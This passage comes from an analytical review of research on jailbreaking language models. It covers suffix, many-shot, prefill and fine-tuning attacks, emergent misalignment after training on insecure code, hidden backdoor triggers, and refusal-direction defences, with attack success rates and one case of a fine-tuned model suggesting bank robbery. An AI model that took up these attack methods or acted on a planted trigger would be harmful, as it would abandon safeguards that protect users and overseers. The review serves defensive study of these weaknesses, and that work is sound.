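Making refusal words more likely almost eliminated harmful answers, much as a prefilled refusal does. Blocking those words had a surprisingly small effect. Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the model can't refuse well without them, but 58.5% of the attacks still failed. The model must have either refused in other ways or given useless answers. Useless answers are quite possible because the block prevented the model from writing "I" or a comma.

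Fine-tuning the instruct model on math problems mixed with harmful examples reduced both its safety and the probabilities it assigned to the safety tokens. A defence that keeps those probabilities near their original values held attack success to 5.8–9.3% on StrongREJECT, but only to 13.5–29.5% on HarmBench. The lower probabilities are probably a symptom of the damage, since anything that weakens refusal will make refusal words less likely, whether the cause lies in the last layer or the first.

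### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, goes beyond a jailbreak because the user doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. In a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

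That follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law and several other subjects. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so lost refusals can't be the whole explanation.

The OpenAI researchers explain it as a change of persona. A model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, and training on bad advice makes the malicious ones more active. The researchers looked for these personas with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many simpler features. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning, then tested the most promising ones by adding or subtracting them. Adding one feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned,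 and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. Training on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. This would make sense if a model learns more about its own character from an assistant's bad answers than from bad text in general.

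The persona seems to exist before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, so the difference in hidden states came from the descriptions. Nadaf extracted a few directions from this difference and removed them from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

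Nadaf also tested whether these persona directions only captured style, such as a formal or casual tone. About 82% of the persona structure lay outside the style directions. The other 18% overlapped with them, which is far more than chance would produce, so persona and style are related but distinct. These results come from one model, and removing the persona directions also stopped it from learning the intended narrow behaviour. The intervention may therefore have prevented emergent misalignment partly by preventing the training from working.

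Another explanation, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that a model becomes broadly misaligned because optimization finds broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the training subject. This fits with the persona account, since a ready-made persona could make the broad solution easier to find.

### Where the wording still matters

Emergent misalignment can depend on the format of the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked it to write its answers in a code format like that of the training data. Xiao and colleagues' experiment with lists and poems produced the same pattern without any harmful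 data. Training on a format weakened refusal most for requests in that format.

A fine-tuned model can therefore depend strongly on style, sometimes because someone deliberately trained it to. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a few meaningless words. The rate of seriously harmful answers was 4.2% without the words and 63.3% with them. Adding the words changes a prompt's style while the model's weights stay fixed, so the content-style model describes their effect on the finished model well, but it doesn't explain how fine-tuning created the dependence.

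Some of the cues are topics rather than styles. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of fish recipes containing poison and safe recipes for other dishes. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip. The effect may depend on how similar the model's internal representation of a prompt is to those of its training examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the more the hidden states for training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them.

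The meaning of the training data also matters. Betley and colleagues found that the same insecure code caused little broad misalignment when the user requests in the training data said it was for a security course. Dubiński and colleagues later showed that GPT-4.1 trained on this data became misaligned when test prompts resembled the training prompts, so the educational framing had confined the problem to certain contexts without removing it.

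### Lost knowledge or a disconnected refusal

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) distinguishes recognizing harm from carrying out a refusal, and notes that a model can lose the second without losing the first. Most of the evidence so far can't separate the two, because either loss would raise attack success, lower the probability of refusal words and weaken activity along the refusal directions. Some experiments could:

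| Test of the fine-tuned model | If it no longer recognizes harm | If it recognizes harm but doesn't act on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a new probe on the hidden states over the request | The probe can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording | The probe works about as well as before |
| Put the original late layers back and keep the fine-tuned early ones | The model still complies | The model refuses again |
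| Add safety examples about one kind of harm | Refusal returns only for similar requests, or spreads to harmless ones | Refusal returns for other kinds of harm but not for harmless requests |

A new probe is needed because fine-tuning may have moved the information to other directions. Swapping layers is better than copying the final hidden state because the restored layers still have to do part of the computation. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since layers from two different models may not work well together.

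The answer may also depend on how much training the model has had. The Llama model that Guo and colleagues had given extra safety training fell from 66.5% to 30.6% on the general knowledge test after training on 5,000 harmless examples. A model that has lost that much general knowledge may well have lost some of its ability to recognize harm too, even though 50 safety examples were enough to make it refuse again.

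A pretrained model with no safety training would be a useful control for all three tests, because models learn a lot about harm from ordinary text. If ten safety examples made this model refuse as reliably as they made the fine-tuned model refuse, the quick recovery would be evidence of what models learn in pretraining and would not show that any of the original safety training had survived.

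## Two attempts at a single explanation for all four attacks

Suffixes, many-shot prompts, prefills and fine-tuning act on a language model at different points, and so far each has needed its own explanation. Some researchers think one explanation can cover all four. Zhou and colleagues keep the content-style model but widen "style" to include suffixes, prefills and half-written answers. Others argue that every jailbreak ultimately weakens the same refusal mechanism inside the language model.

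### Counting everything except intent as style

Zhou and colleagues, who argued that an agreeable opening makes the harm signal decay, describe a model's hidden state as a mixture:

$$h = f(c, s)$$

Here $c$ is the user's intent and $s$ is the context around it, meaning the chat template and any text that follows the request. They compare the hidden state $h$ to a cocktail, with intent as the alcohol and style as the juice and ice. Content and style produce $h$ in this graph, whereas in the graph for images they produce the input. $h$ also depends on the response so far, so an opening that an attacker has written can count as style.

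The aim is a probe $g$ that gives the same output for a request whatever surrounds it. Zhou and colleagues train it by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(h) - g(h^+)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{un}}$$

where $h$ and $h^+$ come from two versions of the same request, such as the plain request and the request with a suffix. The first term penalizes the probe for treating the two versions differently. The second penalizes it for placing different requests close together.

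According to their theorem, a probe that minimizes this loss recovers $c$ "up to an invertible transformation" under two assumptions, independence and connectivity. Independence means that style carries no information about intent, so every style is as likely to accompany a harmful request as a harmless one. Connectivity means that a chain of training pairs links any two styles.

If the first term reaches zero, the probe gives the same output for any two versions that the training paired. Connectivity extends this to versions that were not paired directly. For example, if the plain request is paired with a version that has a suffix and with a version that has an agreeable opening, all three must get the same output. The output then depends only on $c$. A probe that gave one fixed output for everything would also bring the first term to zero, but the second term rules that out, because the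 outputs spread out most when different intents get different outputs. Independence ensures that every intent occurs with every style, so the conclusion covers all combinations.

Because the theorem holds only "up to an invertible transformation", it guarantees a probe that can tell requests apart, but not that the harmful ones end up together. For example, if the only intents are to make poison, bake bread and cook soup, any three distinct points satisfy the theorem, even if the point for poison is right next to the point for bread.

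### Using the probe to train the model

In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues use the probe as part of a reward for reinforcement learning. They give the model a harmful request followed by an agreeable opening, a suffix or the beginning of a harmful answer, and have it write several continuations. Some carry on with the harmful answer and others turn back and refuse. Each continuation earns

$$R = -\sum_t \max\big(0,\; \cos(g(h_t), z) - \tau\big)$$

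where $z$ is the probe's output for the original request and $\tau$ is a threshold, which worked best at 0.2. A harmful continuation of 100 tokens with a cosine of 0.7 would score −50. A refusal whose tokens have a cosine of 0.1 would lose nothing. A separate reward for general quality keeps the model from escaping the penalty by writing nothing at all.

This reward conflicts with the theorem, because a refusal responds to the same request and so leaves the intent $c$ unchanged. A probe that ignored style completely would give a cosine of 1 throughout both the harmful answer and the refusal, and refusals would score better only because they are shorter. The reward can work as intended because the actual probe is not invariant to refusals. Its training data contains no harmful request followed by a refusal, although Zhou and colleagues' statement of independence requires such cases. The probe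 probably acts more like a detector of harmful text as it is being generated.

The trained models did resist attacks much better. The table gives attack success rates for two of the four models, compared with ordinary safety training:

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, before (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, after (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, before (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG suffix | 73.86 | 17.94 | 43.48 | 1.35 |
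| Prefilling | 51.24 | 0.00 | 25.62 | 0.00 |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 49.62 | 0.00 | 8.72 | 0.00 |
| Nested stories (DeepInception) | 86.60 | 24.49 | 88.65 | 0.00 |
| Encrypted request (CodeChameleon) | 96.44 | 24.48 | 93.27 | 26.32 |
| Automated rewording (PAIR) | 28.57 | 17.28 | 36.73 | 16.45 |

Zhou and colleagues reproduced the prefilling baselines themselves but took the others from earlier papers, so some of the differences may come from the test set-up. It is also somewhat unclear which attack the row for harmful examples covers. The original table labels that column ICA, short for in-context attack, which usually uses a handful of examples, but the text names many-shot jailbreaking, which can use hundreds. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about very long prompts.

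After training, automated rewording kept the largest share of its original success on Llama-3.1-8B, and only encrypted requests did better on Qwen2.5-7B. This is odd for a defence based on separating content from style, since the content-style model describes rewording better than it describes any other attack. A more likely cause is the training data, which included suffixes and agreeable openings but no rewordings. Zhou and colleagues' own comparison supports this, because leaving suffixes and partial harmful answers out of the probe's data made the defence much weaker against GCG. Some of the resistance does extend to attacks missing from the data, namely nested stories and runs of examples.

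### Fine-tuning changes the function

The fine-tuning results look even better. Zhou and colleagues used three kinds of training data, modelled on the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, and measured attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Fine-tuning data | No fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Constrained fine-tuning (%) | With the new defence (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
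| Obedient identity | 0.0 | 79.5 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Hidden trigger, trigger present | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | 6.5 |

The columns differ in what they change. Constrained fine-tuning, from later work by Qi and colleagues, changes the attack by limiting how far training can shift the start of a response, while the new defence changes the model before the attack. The paper doesn't state the loss or the number of steps used to attack the defended model, so it is unclear whether that model had the same fine-tuning as the undefended one. This matters because enough training on harmful answers should teach almost any model to give them. A fair comparison would use the same loss, learning rate and number of steps for both models, and report how well each learned the harmful examples.

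In any case, the theorem does not apply to these results, because it concerns a fixed function $f$ and various styles $s$. Fine-tuning replaces $f$ with another function without changing $c$ or $s$, so even a perfect probe for the old hidden states might fail on the new ones.

### Suffixes that only harmful requests receive

The independence assumption fails in the training data. Here are the additions that Zhou and colleagues describe:

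| Text after the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Agreeable opening | Yes | Only in the appendix |
| Optimized suffix | Yes | No |
| Start of a harmful answer | Yes | No |
| Start of a helpful answer | No | Yes |

Their argument for independence rests on a two-by-two grid in the appendix of harmful and harmless requests, each with and without an agreeable opening. The grid leaves out suffixes and partial answers. If half of the requests are harmful, the probability that a request is harmful is 0.5 before one looks at the style and 1 once one sees an optimized suffix, so the style reveals the intent.

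The probe can't rely on the suffix alone, because it also has to match each suffixed request to its plain version. But the training data doesn't prevent it from classifying a harmless request with a suffix as harmful. The model could learn a similar shortcut and refuse any prompt that contains gibberish, which would reduce GCG's success without making the model any better at recognizing intent. Some harmless requests with optimized suffixes would be enough to test this, but Zhou and colleagues' tests of general ability, which cover mathematics, programming and truthfulness, include none.

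Adding suffixes to harmless requests during training would fix the problem for suffixes. Partial answers are harder to handle because they have their own content. If a request for a bread recipe is followed by the first half of a recipe for poison, it is unclear how the right continuation relates to the user's original intent. We therefore can't pair every partial answer with every request and still treat the partial answer as style.

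### What a wider definition costs

Even with perfect training data, a definition of style that covers everything except intent would explain very little. An optimized suffix changes the style, but so does a random suffix of the same length, which usually fails. An agreeable opening changes the style whether it promises instructions or a poem, and harmful examples change it whether there are five or two hundred. Because the widened model counts both successful and failed attacks as changes of style, it can't predict which attacks will work.

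The original model made predictions, and the four requirements for a good fit excluded some attacks. Under a wide definition, suffixes and prefills meet the requirement about changing the text, but only because they are defined that way. A suffix also still depends on the weights.

Zhou and colleagues could reply that they are building a defence and that invariance is a sensible goal whatever causes jailbreaks. A developer wants a model to refuse a harmful request with or without a suffix. The results in the first table, like those of consistency training, suggest that training towards this goal works fairly well. This is a good argument for the training, but in making it they would give up the claim to explain the attacks. The goal also needs limits, since examples and a user's stated purpose can properly change the answer. A distinction between intent and everything else is not enough to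 decide which additions should leave a refusal unchanged.

The other option is to keep the narrow definition of style and add nodes to the graph. With $R$ for the model's next output, the result is

$$S \rightarrow X \leftarrow C, \qquad \theta \rightarrow E \rightarrow X \rightarrow R, \qquad y_{<t} \rightarrow R \leftarrow \theta$$

$E$ is the perturbation from the image graph, here a suffix, and the arrow from the weights $\theta$ shows that the attacker used them to compute it. A prefill enters through the response so far, $y_{<t}$, and fine-tuning changes $\theta$. Many-shot prompts need one more node for the examples, which carry information about the assistant's behaviour and don't depend on the weights.

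This graph makes separate predictions for each attack. Refusing to accept text written on the model's behalf should stop prefilling but not many-shot prompts. Keeping the weights secret should make suffixes harder to find but do nothing about many-shot prompts. Restoring the original weights should undo a fine-tuning attack without any change to the prompt. However, the graph now has an arrow for nearly everything the response depends on. It shows where each attack enters but doesn't explain why the model responds badly to it.

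### A vector that works across jailbreaks

The other attempt starts from the model's internals. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) collected 25 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each kind that worked well, they measured how adding the jailbreak changed the model's hidden state at the end of the instruction, then averaged the change over many requests. They call this average a jailbreak vector.

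They then subtracted each vector from the hidden states while the model responded to jailbreaks of every kind that had previously succeeded. If each kind worked in its own way, a vector from one should do little against the others. The table gives the average success rate that remained, from a starting point of 100%:

| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B (%) | Vicuna 7B (%) | Qwen1.5 14B (%) | MPT 7B (%) |
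| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG suffixes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| A few harmful examples | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| Request for a Wikipedia article | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Random vector | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

Each GCG request had its own unreadable suffix, yet the average vector over those suffixes stopped role-play and formatting jailbreaks. Random vectors also reduced jailbreak success, partly by making the model produce broken answers.

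The vectors were only moderately alike, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. A shared component would explain both findings. For example, the vectors (4, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 4) could represent two jailbreaks, where the first number is the loss of refusal, the second is an effect specific to the first jailbreak, and the third is an effect specific to the second. Their cosine similarity is 16/32, or 0.5. Subtracting either vector restores the 4 units of refusal that the other jailbreak removed.

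Ball and colleagues also found that when they plotted the changes in hidden states, prompts with the same kind of jailbreak clustered together, even the GCG prompts.

One candidate for the common mechanism was that jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful to the model. Effective jailbreaks lowered a measure of harmfulness in most of the models. But the size of the drop had no clear relationship with how well a jailbreak worked, so the drop probably doesn't fully explain their success.

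### Similar models share weaknesses

If jailbreaks exploit something general about how models represent text, models with similar representations should fall to the same prompts. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models, using 33 jailbreak strategies and 313 harmful requests. To measure how similar two models are, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others whose hidden states were nearest. They compared the resulting sets of links, $G$ and $G'$:

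$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If the two models agree on 59 of the 100 neighbours on average, the similarity is 59/141, or about 0.42.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one on another's answers to harmless instructions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks found on the first model transferred better to the second. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in models' representations, beyond any failure of safety training to generalize.

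The training experiment is good evidence that similarity matters, although copying another model's answers may change other things too. But it only compares how the same jailbreak works on different models. Two similar models could share one weakness to suffixes and an unrelated weakness to role-play, and both kinds of jailbreak would transfer between them. So the result is compatible with a common mechanism for both, but isn't evidence for one.

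### Recognizing harm and refusing are different

All four attacks might work because the model fails to recognize harm, or because it fails to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of the request, so a model can judge a request harmless and still refuse it.

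Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal judgement of harm. This supports the view that such fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing. They also built a safeguard from the harmfulness signal, and it detected unsafe requests about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B or better.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B affect the two signals. A persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, much as Chowdhury and colleagues found for role-play. Rewording by PAIR did the opposite, and an attack that hides the request in computer code suppressed both.

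The content-style model predicts the PAIR result, since the new wording keeps the language model from detecting the harmful content. The persona prompt is also readable text, but it works differently. Measuring both signals could therefore separate jailbreaks that disguise content from those that interfere with refusal.

It is also a problem for the idea of a single mechanism. Chua and colleagues write that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but in their own measurements PAIR activated it and the model still complied.

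The harm signal came back once the model began to respond. Over the first 32 response tokens, the signal for persona and PAIR attacks looked much like the signal for ordinary harmful answers. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognizes what it is writing, but part of the signal may reflect the harmful text already written, as with other measurements made this late. The researchers' defence trains the two signals to rise together in both the prompt and the response, and cut average attack success by a factor of more than four on two models.

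### Building several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong (2026) ran the most direct test of the common mechanism in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They measured activity along the refusal direction under six jailbreaks, including GCG, PAIR and a collection of human-written prompts. All six reduced it, by up to 83%. This seems to conflict with the PAIR result from Chua and colleagues, but that result comes from a single late layer, while Coalson and Hong averaged over all layers.

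Because removing one direction is enough to disable refusal, they describe current models as "fail-open", like a door lock that opens when the power goes out. Coalson and Hong's remedy is to train a model that has several independent ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction that controls refusal, remove it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them. The removal is

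$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far. If these directions are the first two axes, the state (3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2), and the model has to learn to refuse using what is left.

Across five models and six attacks, the average success rate was 1.6%, compared with 28.4% for the undefended models. The best of four other defences reached 2.1%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on this method. Removing the directions again after training gave a stronger result. Removing all ten raised Llama3-8B's rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%, but the rate rose to 97% in a version whose training had removed only the latest direction in each round.

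Prefilling is hard for this account to explain. After training, the six prompt attacks succeeded on the same Llama3-8B 0.5% of the time on average, but prefilling succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. The training did help against prefilling on other models, reducing its success to 5.5% or less on three of the five. But if prefilling defeated refusal in the same way as the other attacks, Llama3-8B, which resisted those so well, should have resisted prefilling too.

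But a prefill leaves the refusal signals in the prompt intact. Giving the model ten such signals instead of one helps little if the response has already begun and the model tends to continue it.

A single direction may also be too coarse to describe what the prompt attacks suppress. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, broke the computation of five models into many small features and looked for ones that refusal depends on. Switching off a single feature turned up to 82.5% of refusals into compliance. When PAIR rewrote a refused request into a successful jailbreak, other features suppressed the most important of these refusal features two to four times as strongly as before. Increasing that suppression without changing the prompt raised compliance with requests related to the suppressed feature. Jailbreaks may therefore weaken refusal by suppressing different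 features for different subjects.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Ball and colleagues. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from the prompt's last token whether an attempt would succeed. On new prompts from attacks they were trained on, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% for three of the five models.

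Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Only the probes for a Mistral model without explicit safety training carried over better. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but add that universal features might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

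A probe can accurately predict whether familiar attacks will succeed without learning anything about why they succeed. Suppose one attack works 90% of the time and another 10%. A probe that only identifies which attack was used can predict success for the first and failure for the second, and it will be right 90% of the time. It will be useless on a third attack, but that failure would not show that the third attack works by a different mechanism.

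The result still counts against a strong version of the common-mechanism hypothesis. If every successful jailbreak lowered one clear refusal signal at the end of the prompt, probes trained on nine attacks could have learned that signal and used it to predict success on the tenth. The probes may have missed it because the identity of the attack was easier to learn. Balancing successes and failures within each attack would remove that shortcut and make the test much more informative.

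### The last step and the cause

Ball and colleagues' vectors and Kirch and colleagues' probes may both be picking up something real, because attacks that work in different ways could still have a common effect. A lamp can go out because someone flips the switch, a fuse blows or the power station fails. In every case, current stops flowing through the bulb, and connecting a battery directly to the bulb lights it again. Because the battery works whatever the cause, relighting the bulb doesn't show which one it was.

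Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal signal to a model's hidden states makes it refuse even harmless requests, so we should expect restoring the signal to stop most jailbreaks. In one of Coalson and Hong's tests, an attack that scrambles the order of words reduced the refusal signal by 96.4%. Restoring the signal lowered the attack's success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. This is convincing evidence that the loss of the signal mattered, but it doesn't show why scrambled words caused the loss or whether a suffix causes it in the same way.

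To test whether two attacks share a cause, one has to repair something earlier in the causal chain and see whether the repair works against both. Limiting how strongly the template tokens attend to a few parts of the prompt weakens suffix attacks, but it should not be expected to undo fine-tuning. Extra refusal directions stopped prompt attacks on Llama3-8B but had almost no effect on prefilling.

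The claim is also true by definition if "the refusal mechanism" means whatever makes a model refuse, since every jailbreak would then weaken it. The claim has content only if the term refers to a particular signal at a particular place. If that signal is the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, the claim holds for many prompt attacks but is false for prefilling. For fine-tuning, the evidence suggests that the route to refusal is damaged or that the directions have moved, and it is still unclear which matters more.

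### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues looked for causes in training rather than in hidden states and proposed two. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers far more than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

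They tested the first idea by telling GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. It then complied with 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was just a greeting. To test the second, they encoded requests in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. Their main version of this attack, which also asked for an encoded answer, succeeded on 34% of the requests to GPT-4. It succeeded on only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could mostly not decode the requests, so GPT-4's greater ability had made it more vulnerable to this attack. An attack that combined both ideas succeeded on 56% of the requests to GPT-4.

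Wei and colleagues considered only attackers who type into a chat interface and can't see the weights or alter the message history. Applying their two causes to the four attacks therefore goes beyond their own analysis:

| Attack | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial suffix | The search aims for an agreeable opening, which the model then tends to continue | Safety training contains little text like the suffix |
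| Many-shot prompt | Learning from examples pulls against refusing | Safety training probably covers few prompts of this kind and length |
| Prefilled response | Continuing the text pulls against refusing | Safety training rarely shows a refusal after an agreeable start |
| Fine-tuning | The new training data can conflict with the old | Doesn't apply to the attack itself |

Mismatched generalization is the closer of the two explanations to the content-style model. Both attribute a jailbreak to an unfamiliar form of a request that the model would otherwise refuse, but mismatched generalization requires only a gap in safety training, not a learned false association with style. It can therefore account for a prefill, where the request is familiar but the model has to refuse from an unfamiliar position, after the response has already begun.

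Broader safety training should close a gap in coverage, but a conflict between objectives may persist however many examples developers add. By that test, prefilling looks largely like a gap, since a few hundred examples of late refusals made Llama-2 much more resistant to it. Many-shot jailbreaking is less clear. Anil and colleagues' training only delayed the attack, as one would expect of a conflict with in-context learning, but Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the curve with more varied examples.

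Wei and colleagues' explanation fits fine-tuning least well, because it describes weaknesses that a finished model already has and that an attacker's prompt exposes. Fine-tuning on harmful answers works without such a weakness, because it trains the model to comply. The new objective usually overrides the old one because the model is no longer trained on the old one. This could be called a conflict between objectives, but it happens during training rather than in response to a prompt.
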